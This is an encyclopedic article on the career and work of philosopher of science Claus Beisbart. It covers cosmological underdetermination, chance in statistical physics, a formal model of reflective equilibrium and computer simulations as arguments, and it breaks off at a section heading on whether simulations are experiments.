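# Claus Beisbart: career and work in the philosophy of science

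## From physics to a professorship in Bern, with early work on cosmology and probability

Claus Beisbart, born in 1970, is a philosopher of science at the University of Bern in Switzerland. He holds doctorates in physics and philosophy. His publications deal with what astronomers can know about the universe as a whole, the meaning of probabilities in physics, computer simulation as a scientific method and, more recently, machine learning. He has also written on Kant, voting systems and how people can justify their moral views.

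Philosophers of science examine how the sciences arrive at knowledge and how far their methods can be trusted. They have long written about theories and experiments, but their interest in computer models is newer. A model is a simplified representation of some part of the world, called its target system. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations to relate the temperature, pressure and wind in each box to those in its neighbours. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a computer simulation solves them approximately, usually in many small time steps, to trace how the system changes. Beisbart remarked in the Oeschger Centre's *How climate science and philosophy learn from each other* (2015) that measured data are also handled by people and rest on model assumptions, so it is often hard to draw a line between data and simulation results.

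### Studies and posts

Beisbart studied mathematics, physics and philosophy in Munich and Tübingen. According to the University of Pittsburgh, he received his physics doctorate from LMU Munich in 2001 with a dissertation on cosmology and then worked as a physics postdoc in Oxford.

The dissertation, which RelBib's *Beisbart, Claus 1970-* lists as *Measuring Cosmic Structure*, dealt with the statistics of how galaxies are distributed in space. Galaxies gather in clusters and filaments with large voids between them, and cosmologists need to describe this pattern in numbers to compare a theory with a galaxy survey. The standard tool is the two-point correlation function ξ(r). If n is the average density of galaxies, the probability of finding one galaxy in each of two small volumes dV₁ and dV₂ at distance r is n²[1 + ξ(r)]dV₁dV₂. A positive ξ(r) means there are more pairs at that distance than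 a random scatter would produce. Among other things, the function leaves out the shapes of clusters and all differences between individual galaxies. Beisbart worked with measures that include this information. Minkowski functionals describe a shape through its volume, surface area and curvature. Mark correlations attach a property such as brightness to each galaxy and show whether that property varies with the distance to other galaxies. With the cosmologist Martin Kerscher, he found that galaxies in close pairs are brighter on average than galaxies in general.

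Back in Munich, Beisbart completed his second doctorate in 2004 with the dissertation "Reasons for Action. Motivation, Rationality, Normativity", which examined the considerations for and against doing something. He spent 2004 and 2005 in Konstanz in the research group Philosophy, Probability and Modeling. The philosopher Stephan Hartmann (curriculum vitae, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, 2023) directed the group and later became a frequent co-author. Beisbart then moved to TU Dortmund University. From there he went to Pittsburgh as a visiting fellow in 2008–09, with a project on the foundations of cosmology, and also spent time in Reykjavik.

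German-speaking universities traditionally expect a future professor to have a habilitation, a qualification after the doctorate that usually involves a second large thesis. Beisbart's habilitation dealt partly with the validation of computer simulations, which means checking that their results fit the system being simulated. In September 2011 Bern advertised a full or associate professorship with a focus on philosophy of science. According to the advertisement, preserved in Wüthrich's mailing-list message *Job ad University of Berne* (2011), the university wanted someone who could form a bridge between philosophy and other sciences. Beisbart took up the post in 2012 as an associate professor.

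The University of Bern's staff page lists Beisbart as "Professor extraordinarius", the associate rank. Some online profiles call him a full professor, but the university's title is the better guide. Philosophie.ch, a Swiss philosophy portal, gives the same title as the university and also lists him as managing director. He is also an affiliated professor at Bern's Center for Space and Habitability and has been an adjunct researcher at the Oeschger Centre, the university's institute for climate research. While at Bern, he has worked with Georg Brun and Gregor Betz on a formal model of justification, and has also worked on the interpretability of machine learning.

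In January 2015 Beisbart became one of the three editors of the *Journal for General Philosophy of Science*, succeeding Gregor Schiemann (Beisbart, Krohs and Pulte 2015, *Editorial*). According to the University of Bern's publication list, he edited the volumes up to 2020. His term probably ended around the turn of 2021, since Guido Bacciagaluppi was an editor from 2021, according to the journal, and Beisbart was no longer on the masthead by 2025.

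### Can anyone know what the whole universe is like?

Beisbart's project in Pittsburgh grew out of the difficulty that cosmologists want to describe the whole universe but can observe only part of it. Because light travels at a finite speed, signals can have reached Earth only from a limited region of space and time, called Earth's past light cone. Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in Cosmology*, calls roughly this region the "observable universe". Telescopes can observe only part of it, because the universe was opaque to light for about its first 400,000 years.

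Cosmologists try to find a spacetime model, a solution of Einstein's theory of gravitation, general relativity. Such a model consists of a four-dimensional set of points M, each a place at a time, and a metric g, which fixes the distances and durations between neighbouring points. Einstein proposed the first such model in 1917. As *Spacetime Models for Cosmology* (2025) describes it, matter fills space like an even dust, and each speck keeps a constant distance from its neighbours. Edwin Hubble's measurements of receding galaxies ruled out this static universe, according to *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025), and cosmologists turned to expanding models. General relativity allows an enormous number of other models.

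Underdetermination is the situation in which the available evidence fits several rival theories or models. Philosophers mostly discuss it for theories. They ask, for instance, whether some quite different theory of electrons could account for everything anyone observes. Butterfield points out that cosmologists meet the problem elsewhere: they take general relativity as given and ask which of its many models is the right one. (He thanks Beisbart, among others, for stressing how loosely people use the words "theory" and "model".)

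The philosopher JB Manchak showed in 2009 and 2011 how serious the problem is, building on work that Clark Glymour and David Malament published in 1977. The past of a point p in spacetime, written I⁻(p), is the set of points from which a signal slower than light can reach p. An ideal observer at p could know at most the complete geometry of I⁻(p). A spacetime (M, g) is observationally indistinguishable from another, (M′, g′), if for every point p in M there is a point p′ in M′ whose past has exactly the same geometry. Manchak proved that every spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from one with a different overall geometry, except for causally bizarre spacetimes in which some observer's past contains the entire spacetime. For the proof, he constructed the second spacetime by copying patches of the original and stringing them out separately, which Butterfield compares to hanging shirts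 on a clothes-line. The new spacetime can lack isotropy, sameness in all directions, even if the original has it.

Butterfield discusses the worry that such constructions are "unphysical". Ordinary physics cannot exclude the second spacetime, however, because the theorem still holds if that spacetime must obey the same local laws at every point. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Philosopher JB Manchak discusses. Curious whether other philosophers of science concur?* (2025) concluded that anyone who wants to break the underdetermination has to assume something about the universe's global properties, and that it is unclear what could justify that assumption.

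Cosmologists do make such an assumption. According to the cosmological principle, the universe is, on large scales, homogeneous (the same at every place) and isotropic. The Wire's *Cosmology without philosophy is like a ship without a hull* explains isotropy with the view from a ship in mid-ocean, which is the same all round until land comes into sight. If the principle holds, the geometry of the universe takes the form

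ds² = −c²dt² + a(t)² [dr²/(1 − kr²) + r²dΩ²].

Here ds is the interval between two neighbouring events, c the speed of light, t a time that applies to the whole universe, r a distance coordinate and dΩ an angle on the sky. The principle leaves open only the function a(t), which describes how distances grow over time, and the constant k, which gives the curvature of space. Without the principle, the metric has ten components that can each vary from point to point. The assumption therefore reduces an unmanageable range of models to a small family, from which cosmologists can select one using a few measurements.

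None of this makes the principle true, and its history supports it less than one might hope. Beisbart traced that history in a talk, *How to Argue Concerning Theoretic Principles*. Giordano Bruno suggested in 1584, on theological grounds, that matter fills infinite space more or less evenly. The idea causes trouble in Newton's physics, because the gravitational force on a body in an infinite uniform universe has no definite value. General relativity removed this problem. Edward Milne gave the principle its name in 1935, when data were sparse and errors large. Some defenders held that it follows naturally from general covariance, a principle behind Einstein's theory, but Beisbart thinks this kind of argument has little success in cosmology. He finds it more important that the principle was fruitful, in that it picks out solutions that physicists can write down and work with. Fruitfulness is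 a good reason to use an assumption, but less clearly a reason to believe it.

*Can We Justifiably Assume the Cosmological Principle in Order to Break Model Underdetermination in Cosmology?* (Beisbart 2009) assesses several strategies for justifying belief in the principle, including an appeal to initial conditions. On this strategy, if a large set of possible early states would develop into a uniform universe, we should expect uniformity. But comparing sets of initial states requires a way of measuring their size, and general relativity does not supply an agreed one. Calculations by Barry Collins and Stephen Hawking in 1973 even suggested the opposite, because they found that homogeneous models rarely become isotropic at late times, with those that do forming a vanishingly small share. Many cosmologists would now appeal to inflation, a conjectured burst of very fast expansion that would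 smooth out early irregularities. However, inflation would have begun about 10⁻³⁵ seconds after the Big Bang, and Butterfield advises caution about it because the physics of that period is so uncertain. Even if inflation smoothed a region larger than we can see, the universe beyond that region might not be uniform.

Another strategy is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, has almost the same temperature in every direction. A uniform universe would explain this well, but so would one that is uniform to somewhat beyond our horizon and irregular further away. No observation made from Earth today favours either. The uniform universe is simpler, but that justifies accepting it only if there are grounds for thinking that the simpler hypothesis is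 more likely to be true of regions nobody can inspect.

That leaves induction, in which we find uniformity in the part of the universe we observe and infer that the rest is similar. Pollsters also generalise from a sample, but they draw people at random, whereas cosmologists have one connected sample from around a single place. If space is infinite, that sample is a vanishing fraction of the whole. Even within the sample, comparing distant galaxies with nearby ones requires assumptions about how the universe has changed, because the light from distant galaxies left them long ago. Beisbart notes in his talk that many observations and calibrations already rely on the cosmological principle. Butterfield mentions models without homogeneity that matched the data of the time without dark energy, the unknown component that cosmologists otherwise invoke to explain why the expansion is speeding up.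 He expected new observations to settle that dispute, but we would learn no more about the regions beyond the horizon from observations of the same kind.

Beisbart concluded that nobody had yet given a convincing justification of the principle, though he added that this conclusion depends on results that may need revision. Butterfield similarly held that the principle works well as an idealised description of the observable universe but is very hard to justify beyond it. Beisbart posed the problem only for a cosmology that aims at knowledge of the whole universe. A cosmologist who claims only to describe the observable part can accept Manchak's theorem, but must then leave open whether space is finite.

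Beisbart returned to that last question in 2022, in "What Is the Spatiotemporal Extension of the Universe?", which compares present-day underdetermination with Kant's first antinomy. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant offered one proof that the world has a beginning in time and limits in space, and another that it has neither. He concluded from this conflict that the question itself rests on a mistake, because it treats the world as a complete whole that exists independently of possible experience. The modern impasse arises instead from the limits of observation. Measurements put the curvature of space close to zero. A slightly positive curvature would make space finite, while a flat space could go on forever or close up on itself like the surface of a ring, and observations may never show which is the case. *Logic of Cosmology Revisited* credits Milton Munitz (1951) with clarifying how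 Kant's arguments fail against relativistic cosmology, but this criticism of Kant's proofs doesn't resolve the underdetermination.

The other paper of 2022 has the title "Can Cosmologists Really Measure the Age of the Universe?" The doubt is easy to motivate with numbers, because no clock has run since the Big Bang and cosmologists calculate the age from a model. For a flat universe that obeys the cosmological principle, the age is

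t₀ = (1/H₀) ∫₀¹ da / (a √(Ω_m a⁻³ + Ω_Λ)),

where H₀ is the present expansion rate and Ω_m and Ω_Λ are the shares of matter and dark energy. Butterfield gives the consensus values of the time as about 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec for H₀, 27 per cent matter and 73 per cent dark energy. With these the formula yields about 13.9 billion years. Keep the same expansion rate, suppose that there is only matter, and the age drops to 9.3 billion. Other evidence constrains the choice, for example the ages of the oldest stars, so the figure is far from arbitrary. Still, it is only as secure as the model, and without something like the cosmological principle there may be no common time in which the universe has a single age.

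### Probability and chance

Hartmann and Beisbart edited *Probabilities in Physics* (2011), a volume about what physicists mean when they state a probability. Everyone agrees on the mathematical rules of probability, but not on what the numbers describe. Objectivists hold that a radioactive atom's fifty per cent chance of decaying within the hour is a fact about the world, while subjective Bayesians hold that it expresses a reasonable degree of belief. Quantum mechanics is awkward for the Bayesians because it seems to contain chances that no further knowledge would remove. Statistical physics, the theory of heat and gases in terms of their particles, is awkward for the objectivists because it uses probabilities even when it treats the particles' motion as fully deterministic. This suggests that the probabilities merely reflect our ignorance, but that view is also hard to accept, because ice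 melts in warm water regardless of what anyone knows.

Humean accounts of chance may solve this problem. They are named after David Hume, who doubted that nature contains necessary connections over and above what actually happens. David Lewis developed the idea in the twentieth century. He treated the complete history of the world as a gigantic list of particular facts, which various systems of statements might summarise. A system is better the simpler and more informative it is. If it assigns probabilities, it is also better the higher the probability it gives to what actually happened, which Lewis called fit. The laws of nature are the regularities in the system that best balances these virtues, and chances are nothing more than the probabilities that system assigns. For example, a record of a million coin tosses might show about half heads and no obvious pattern. Reciting the whole record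 would be informative but far too long, whereas "Each toss has a chance of one half, independently of the others" is short and fits well.

David Albert and Barry Loewer applied this to statistical physics in the tradition of Ludwig Boltzmann. Many different arrangements of particles, or microstates, look the same to us and make up one macrostate, such as "ice cube in warm water". Boltzmann saw that the overwhelming majority of these microstates lead to melted ice. Albert and Loewer proposed a best system with three parts: the deterministic laws of motion, the statement that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and a uniform probability distribution over the microstates in that macrostate. Together, these imply a probability for the melting of any ice cube. Since Humean chances are features of a summary, they can lie between 0 and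 1 even if the laws are deterministic.

In the 2014 paper "Good Just Isn't Good Enough", Beisbart objected that the Boltzmannian package, though good, may not be the best system, which Lewis's definition of chance requires. If some rival beats it, its probabilities are not chances, however well they serve physicists. A small calculation shows why this is a serious worry. Let V be the volume of the initial macrostate in the abstract space of all microstates, and let h be the volume of the part that leads to the large-scale history our world has actually had. The uniform distribution gives that history the probability h/V. Now spread the probability uniformly over a region a thousandth of the size that still contains the whole of that part. The history's probability becomes 1000h/V, so the rival fits a thousand times better with the same laws. Its only disadvantage is the extra words needed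 to describe the smaller region, and since h is minute compared with V, far larger gains are possible.

A Humean can reply that those extra words make the rival system much less simple. The microstates that lead to our history are presumably scattered through the macrostate in a very complicated way, and a description that singles out a region around them might be longer than the history itself. This is plausible and may well be right for most rivals, but it does not rule out a rival with a modest, easily described restriction and a modest gain in fit. To rule that out, one would need to know how much simplicity is worth how much fit, which Lewis left vague. Defenders can also try to measure fit differently, or argue that the leading systems agree about ice cubes and gases even where they disagree about the universe as a whole. Until someone establishes one of these replies, the claim that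 statistical physics deals in Humean chances rests on a conjecture about which system is best.

Beisbart kept the Humean approach and, in "A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities" (2016), combined it with an older idea that goes back to Johannes von Kries, which explains probabilities by the range of initial conditions leading to each outcome. On a roulette wheel, tiny differences in the initial spin switch the result between red and black, so almost any smooth distribution over the spins gives nearly the same odds. When the dynamics work this way, it matters much less which initial distribution belongs to the best system.

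Beisbart also uses probability in his work on voting. On the usual Banzhaf measure, a voter's power is the probability that their vote decides the outcome if all the others vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. Real voters influence one another. Beisbart and the philosopher Luc Bovens (2011) used causal models to extend the measure to such cases. With Hartmann, he compared decision rules by the welfare they produce when what benefits one state also affects others (2010).

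## A formal model of reflective equilibrium

With Georg Brun, a philosopher in Bern, and Gregor Betz of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Beisbart has studied reflective equilibrium, a method of justifying views in which a person adjusts particular judgments and a general theory to each other until they fit. According to the project's website, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Swiss and German research foundations funded the work.

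Nelson Goodman proposed the method of reflective equilibrium in 1954 to explain how people can justify rules of logic. We change a rule if it permits an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and used it to defend his principles of justice. Suppose someone believes that we must always save as many lives as possible, but also that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. She can qualify her principle or change her mind about pushing the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* suggests that philosophers are probably using the method wherever they support principles with arguments and examples.

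Most descriptions of the method do not specify how many judgments one may give up for a simpler principle, or how well a theory must fit a set of judgments. Richard Foley and Timothy Williamson therefore objected that the method is uninformative. If it consists only of weighing all one's reasons and settling conflicts as one thinks best, any reasonable inquiry counts as an application of it.

### The parts of the model

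In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded by turning the method into rules that a computer can follow. They represent a topic by a fixed pool of N sentences and their negations, linked by valid arguments. One example argument has two premises, that in some trolley cases it is wrong to sacrifice the single person and that in every trolley case it is impossible to save both that person and the group. It concludes that it is not always obligatory to save the largest number.

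A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts at a given stage. She may accept a sentence, its negation or neither, but not both. Her commitments may still contradict each other in less obvious ways. For example, she might accept both premises of the trolley argument and deny its conclusion. Her theory, T, is also a set of sentences from the pool, and it must be fully consistent. These sentences are called principles. T̄ is everything that follows from the theory, including the principles themselves.

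Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. Account measures how well the two match:

A(C, T) = G(D_{0, 0.3, 1, 1}(C, T̄) / N), where G(x) = 1 − x².

D is the sum of penalties over the N pairs, and its four subscripts are the possible penalties. The penalty is 0 where commitments and theory agree or both leave the pair open, 0.3 where the theory implies a sentence on which the person has no view, 1 where she has a commitment that the theory leaves open, and 1 where the two contradict each other. Because of the square, a small mismatch has very little effect and each further one has a larger effect.

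Systematicity rewards theories that have few principles and many consequences:

S(T) = G((|T| − 1) / |T̄|),

where |T| is the number of principles and |T̄| the number of sentences that follow from them. An empty theory scores 0. Faithfulness measures how much of the initial commitments, C₀, the person has kept:

F(C | C₀) = G(D_{0, 0, 1, 1}(C₀, C) / N).

Dropping or reversing an initial commitment costs 1, while adding new ones costs nothing. The overall score is a weighted sum:

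Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A A(C, T) + α_S S(T) + α_F F(C | C₀).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For their examples, Beisbart and colleagues chose 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. They left open whether the method prescribes certain weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether people may choose their own. If anyone may choose the weights freely, the method is again open to the old complaint that it is vague, because people can then defend very different views by weighting the measures differently.

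### How a run works and why it ends

The person starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. She searches all consistent theories for the one that gives the highest Z with her current commitments. Then she holds that theory fixed and searches all permitted sets of commitments for the best one. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. When several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

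Such a run must end, because the number of positions is finite and she can never return to one she has left. She keeps her position in a tie and changes it only when Z rises. With seven pairs, for instance, she can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments.

At the stopping point, no change to the theory alone or to the commitments alone would raise Z, but changing both at once still might. A stopping point is therefore not always a global optimum, a position with the highest possible Z. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the person's commitments are exactly the claims that follow from the theory.

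One of the paper's examples has seven sentences. Sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and ¬s₆ (the negation of s₆), while s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and ¬s₄. The person starts with s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆ and s₇. These are consistent, but none implies another, and no single principle covers them all. Beisbart and colleagues list the steps of the run, and the scores below follow from their formulas.

| Step | Change | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
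|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes s₂ and s₃ | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 2 | She accepts all that follows from it: ¬s₁, s₂, s₃, ¬s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | The theory shrinks to s₂ | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | She drops s₃ from her commitments | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In step 1 she could have chosen s₂ alone, but two of her commitments would then have clashed with the theory or gone unexplained, and Z would have been only 0.952. After step 2 her commitments and the theory match perfectly, so removing s₃ from the theory lowers account slightly and raises systematicity by more. Steps 5 and 6 change nothing, and she has reached a full equilibrium. She has kept three of her five initial commitments, given up s₃ and reversed s₄.

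Moving just 0.05 of the weight from systematicity to faithfulness would change the ending, because dropping s₃ in step 4 would no longer improve the score. The run would then stop short of a full equilibrium, with a commitment that the theory does not explain. The result also depends on chance, because in step 1 a theory consisting of s₁ and s₇ scores exactly as high as one consisting of s₂ and s₃. A person who happened to pick the theory with s₁ and s₇ would end up accepting s₄ and rejecting s₆, the reverse of the result above.

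### Half a million simulated cases

Beisbart and colleagues also tested this seven-sentence example with 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95 per cent of cases the process stopped at a point with the best possible score, and three quarters of those points were full equilibria. DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary by Betz's group, concludes that the stepwise process probably leads to full equilibrium and that this amounts to an instrumental justification of the method.

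Later tests support this much less. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) set up 576,000 cases. For each pool size, from six to nine pairs, they generated 50 random networks of arguments and 20 random sets of starting commitments, which they combined with 36 sets of weights and four variants of the model. Two variants replace the square in G with a linear function, since the 2021 paper gave no reason for the square. Two let the person change her attitude to only one sentence per step, which is closer to what people can manage. They had to stop 2,765 cases that became too long or branched too often.

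| Variant | Stopping points with the best score | Best positions that runs reached | Stopping points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Original, one sentence per step | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Linear, one sentence per step | 45% | 14% | 20% |

The results behind these averages varied widely with the weights. When the original model had weights of 0.1 for account, 0.7 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, 98 per cent of stopping points had the best score, but almost none was a full equilibrium, because a person who cares so little about account will put up with many commitments that her simple theory leaves unexplained. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, 66 per cent had the best score and 52 per cent were full equilibria. The two tested settings closest to the weights of the 2021 paper gave 15 and 31 per cent full equilibria,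 compared with about 71 per cent in the earlier simulation. Most of that early success therefore seems to come from the tidy example. But random networks of arguments may be no closer to real debates, so the later figures don't show how often people would succeed.

The linear variants behave oddly in another way. If account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, the person gives up none of her initial commitments at a global optimum. A linear function penalizes each lost commitment equally, so the larger weight always determines the outcome, whereas squaring allows compromises.

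According to the report's closing *Summary*, no variant comes out best overall, and the measure of systematicity is flawed because any theory with exactly one principle scores a perfect 1, even if nothing else in the pool follows from it. The pools are also small. A reconstruction of Judith Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25 pairs, which would mean comparing about 850 billion sets of commitments in a single step.

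### Is the method worth defending?

The model shows that reflective equilibrium can be spelled out consistently, which is a good answer to the charge of vagueness. Whether a view in equilibrium is justified is a separate question. Beisbart and Brun (2024) worried that defenders had been answering each critic with a slightly different version of the method. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, they collected the main objections and looked for a single version that survives them all.

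Many critics distrust the judgments from which reflective equilibrium starts. Peter Singer and Richard Hare argued that our moral intuitions often come from prejudice or religious upbringing. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of red, black is due. Someone who holds a principle that fits this reasoning seems to be in equilibrium and yet plainly wrong. Rawls had tried to admit only judgments that people make confidently and without hesitation, but Beisbart and Brun think such a filter needs its own justification. They rely instead on background theories, as in wide reflective equilibrium. Probability theory contradicts the gambler's belief, and theories of perception, memory or intuition can show which judgments to distrust. Beisbart and Brun add that justification never guarantees truth and that some bad starting points may lead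 to no equilibrium.

This works for a gambler who has reason to accept probability theory. It works less well for someone whose background theories are as bad as her judgments, because those theories get their own justification from reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun accept part of this consequence, since they hold that a person can be justified in believing something that others know to be false. The simulations suggest that much depends on the background theories. When the original model started from inconsistent commitments, only 46 per cent of the stopping points that Freivogel and Cacean recorded had consistent commitments. The 2021 model has no separate place for background theories, although one can build them into the arguments.

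Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that the method merely reshuffles a person's initial prejudices. Beisbart and Brun reply that respect for the initial commitments only has to prevent a change of subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no force would hardly be a theory of promises. Simplicity, scope and other theoretical virtues can force revisions even where there is no contradiction. The run above supports their reply, since the person started with consistent commitments and still gave up two of the five. But she would have kept one of those two if faithfulness had been given slightly more weight, so the method's conservatism depends on a choice of weights that nobody has yet justified.

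Another worry is that a well-constructed fairy tale is also coherent, so if coherence were all that mattered, the method would create justification out of nothing. Beisbart and Brun therefore give up the idea that reflective equilibrium is a pure coherence theory. They require that some commitments in the final position have credibility of their own, for instance because they rest on observation. This credibility is too weak to justify a commitment by itself, but coherence can strengthen it. Brandt had objected that believing something firmly doesn't make it credible. Beisbart and Brun answer that people are reasonably good at judging what is credible, and that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to assume this.

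This reply leaves out the hardest step, which is to show that coherence can raise weak credibility to the level that justification requires. Beisbart and Brun say openly that they assume this is possible. The 2021 model can't supply this step, because faithfulness treats all initial commitments alike, whether they rest on careful observation or on a hunch.

They respond similarly to the objection that simple, coherent theories need not be true. In their view, the method provides the justification needed for understanding a subject rather than the kind required for knowledge. Truth is then one aim among several. A critic who wants to know which moral views are true will not find this very satisfying. Beisbart has also worked on understanding with Brun and Christoph Baumberger.

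### Several equilibria, and where the debate stands

People who start from different commitments may reach different equilibria, and Singer and Hare concluded that the method is relativist or subjectivist. Beisbart and Brun reply that two people can both be justified in holding views that contradict each other, for instance because they have different evidence. The example above shows that even the same starting commitments can lead to two equilibria. Beisbart and Brun attribute such cases to people's limited capacities or to underdetermination, both of which they think any theory of justification has to allow for. Physicists face rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, each better by some standards and worse by others, and nobody expects a new theory of justification to decide between them.

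One can partly calculate how much disagreement remains. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025), the introduction to a collection of twelve papers in *Synthese*, reports a simulation study in which Freivogel used the 2021 model and the method reduced disagreement without removing it. A single starting point fairly often led to only one result, but different starting points rarely led to the same one. Still, pairs of final positions were incompatible much less often than pairs of initial positions, and there were far fewer equilibria than possible starting points.

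Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). They found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach one. In their contribution to the *Synthese* collection, agreement became more likely when members shared their judgments about particular cases with more of the others. Folke Tersman proposes in the same collection that people should not use a judgment as input if their peers dispute it. This would remove some sources of conflict but, as Tersman concedes, also leave fewer judgments to decide between theories.

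It is also unclear whether real people can use the method. Beisbart and Brun treat full equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach, perhaps by changing one or a few commitments at a time. In the 2024 tests, however, the original model reached the best score less than half as often when it changed one sentence per step. Larger steps might help, but they quickly make the search unmanageable again. Beisbart and Brun say that nobody can judge this objection properly until philosophers have studied the process in more detail.

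Philosophers still disagree about what reflective equilibrium is. According to Brun and colleagues, Michael Schmidt reduces it to four minimal conditions, including a readiness to revise any belief. Finnur Dellsén defines the final state in terms of degrees of belief and leaves open how a person reaches it. Ben Martin argues that logicians do better with "predictivism", which tests logical theories by their explanatory power and by whether their predictions agree with accepted judgments. He objects that reflective equilibrium requires only coherence, but this doesn't apply to Beisbart and Brun's version, which also requires theoretical virtues. He also holds that some judgments, such as those about the acceptability of certain inferences in mathematical proofs, are not open to revision. This does conflict with Beisbart and Brun's account, on which a person may have to revise any judgment.

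## Computer simulations as arguments, and why they are opaque

Astronomers have shown that the planets would greatly disturb small bodies on circular orbits almost anywhere in the solar system. They did this by running simulations, without observing any such bodies. In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) asked how scientists can learn something new about a system from a simulation. His answer, the argument view, is that a computer simulation can be reconstructed as an argument and that running it carries out that argument. Scientists put in what they already know, and the computer derives consequences that nobody had worked out before.

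### The argument view

Beisbart took the idea from John Norton, a philosopher of science in Pittsburgh, who holds that thought experiments are arguments. In a famous example, Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the two together weigh more and should fall faster than either. Galileo needed no new observation to find this contradiction in his opponents' beliefs. Norton claims that one can reconstruct every thought experiment as an argument that supports the conclusion equally well, and that anyone who performs the thought experiment goes through this argument. Beisbart has reservations, because people who imagine such a scene often just see what would happen. He thinks the two claims fit simulations better, since no one just sees the result of a simulation immediately.

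The reconstruction thesis concerns justification and holds that for each simulation there is an argument with the same power to produce knowledge. Some premises describe the initial state of the system, others describe how its state changes from one moment to the next, and the conclusion describes its later states. Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that swings from the ceiling while someone pushes it and friction slows it down. The equation for its motion often has no exact solution that anyone can write down, so a computer divides time into short steps. In the Euler method, the simplest of its kind, the computer calculates each new position by assuming that the gum keeps its old speed for the whole step.

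A falling ball can serve as a simpler illustration. It starts from rest, gravity accelerates it at 10 m/s², and the computer takes two steps of 0.1 seconds. Let x be the distance fallen in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The argument then runs as follows:

1. At the start, x = 0 and v = 0.
2. In each step, x grows by 0.1 × v, where v is the speed at the beginning of the step.
3. In each step, v grows by 0.1 × 10 = 1.
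4. Therefore, after two steps, x = 0.1 and v = 2.

During the first step the ball gains speed but stays where it is, because its old speed was zero. During the second it moves 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 metres. This conclusion follows from the premises, but the exact formula x = ½gt² gives 0.2 metres. The error comes from premise 2, since a real ball speeds up during each step. To learn anything about the real ball, one needs a further premise about approximation, for example that the calculated distance is off by at most 0.1 metres. It then follows, correctly, that the ball has fallen by between 0 and 0.2 metres, though one hardly needs a computer to work this out.

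Smaller steps give a better result. With four steps of 0.05 seconds the ball falls 0.15 metres, so halving the step halves the error. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, point out that the error of the Euler method generally shrinks roughly in proportion to the step. Scientists can therefore estimate the error without knowing the exact solution. They halve the step and take the original error to be about twice the change in the result. For the ball, the change is 0.05 metres and the original error was 0.1 metres.

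Beisbart considers several places where the approximation might enter the argument. The conclusion can state that the system has approximately the calculated values, the scientist can draw a separate inference from the calculated values to the original equation, or the premises can state that the system approximately follows certain equations. Computers also round numbers, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ may give 10¹⁰. If a reconstruction includes every such detail, its premises no longer express what scientists believe about the world, but if it keeps to what they believe, it no longer describes exactly what the computer did. Beisbart takes a middle course and accepts that the same run may have several good reconstructions. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but much then depends on the scientist's reasons for thinking that the errors are small.

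Many simulations also contain assumptions known to be false. For example, cosmologists simulate galaxy formation with particles that do not exist. Beisbart suggests that the argument is then about a model, and that scientists draw conclusions about the universe from the model in a further step. Alternatively, the argument's premises could be that matter is distributed as if such particles had produced the distribution. Either way, running the simulation doesn't show that the model resembles the universe closely enough.

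According to the bolder practice thesis, the reconstructing argument is actually carried out when a simulation runs, although neither the scientist nor the computer seems to be reasoning at that moment. Beisbart relies on the extended mind hypothesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In their example, a man called Otto always carries a notebook that contains the address of a museum. They hold that Otto has a belief about the address even when he couldn't recall it without the notebook. Beisbart similarly treats the scientist and the computer as one coupled system. He counts the values stored between two steps as this system's beliefs, because the scientist could read them out and would accept them. He counts each update as a step of reasoning, because it follows rules that she endorses.

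Even someone who accepts the story about Otto may doubt this, because Otto consults his notebook, whereas nobody looks at most of the intermediate values in a large simulation. Beisbart concedes that the practice thesis may be true only if we stretch the notion of reasoning a bit. Most of his account needs only the reconstruction thesis, which does not depend on the practice thesis, because premises support a conclusion regardless of who or what goes through the steps.

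### Are simulations experiments?

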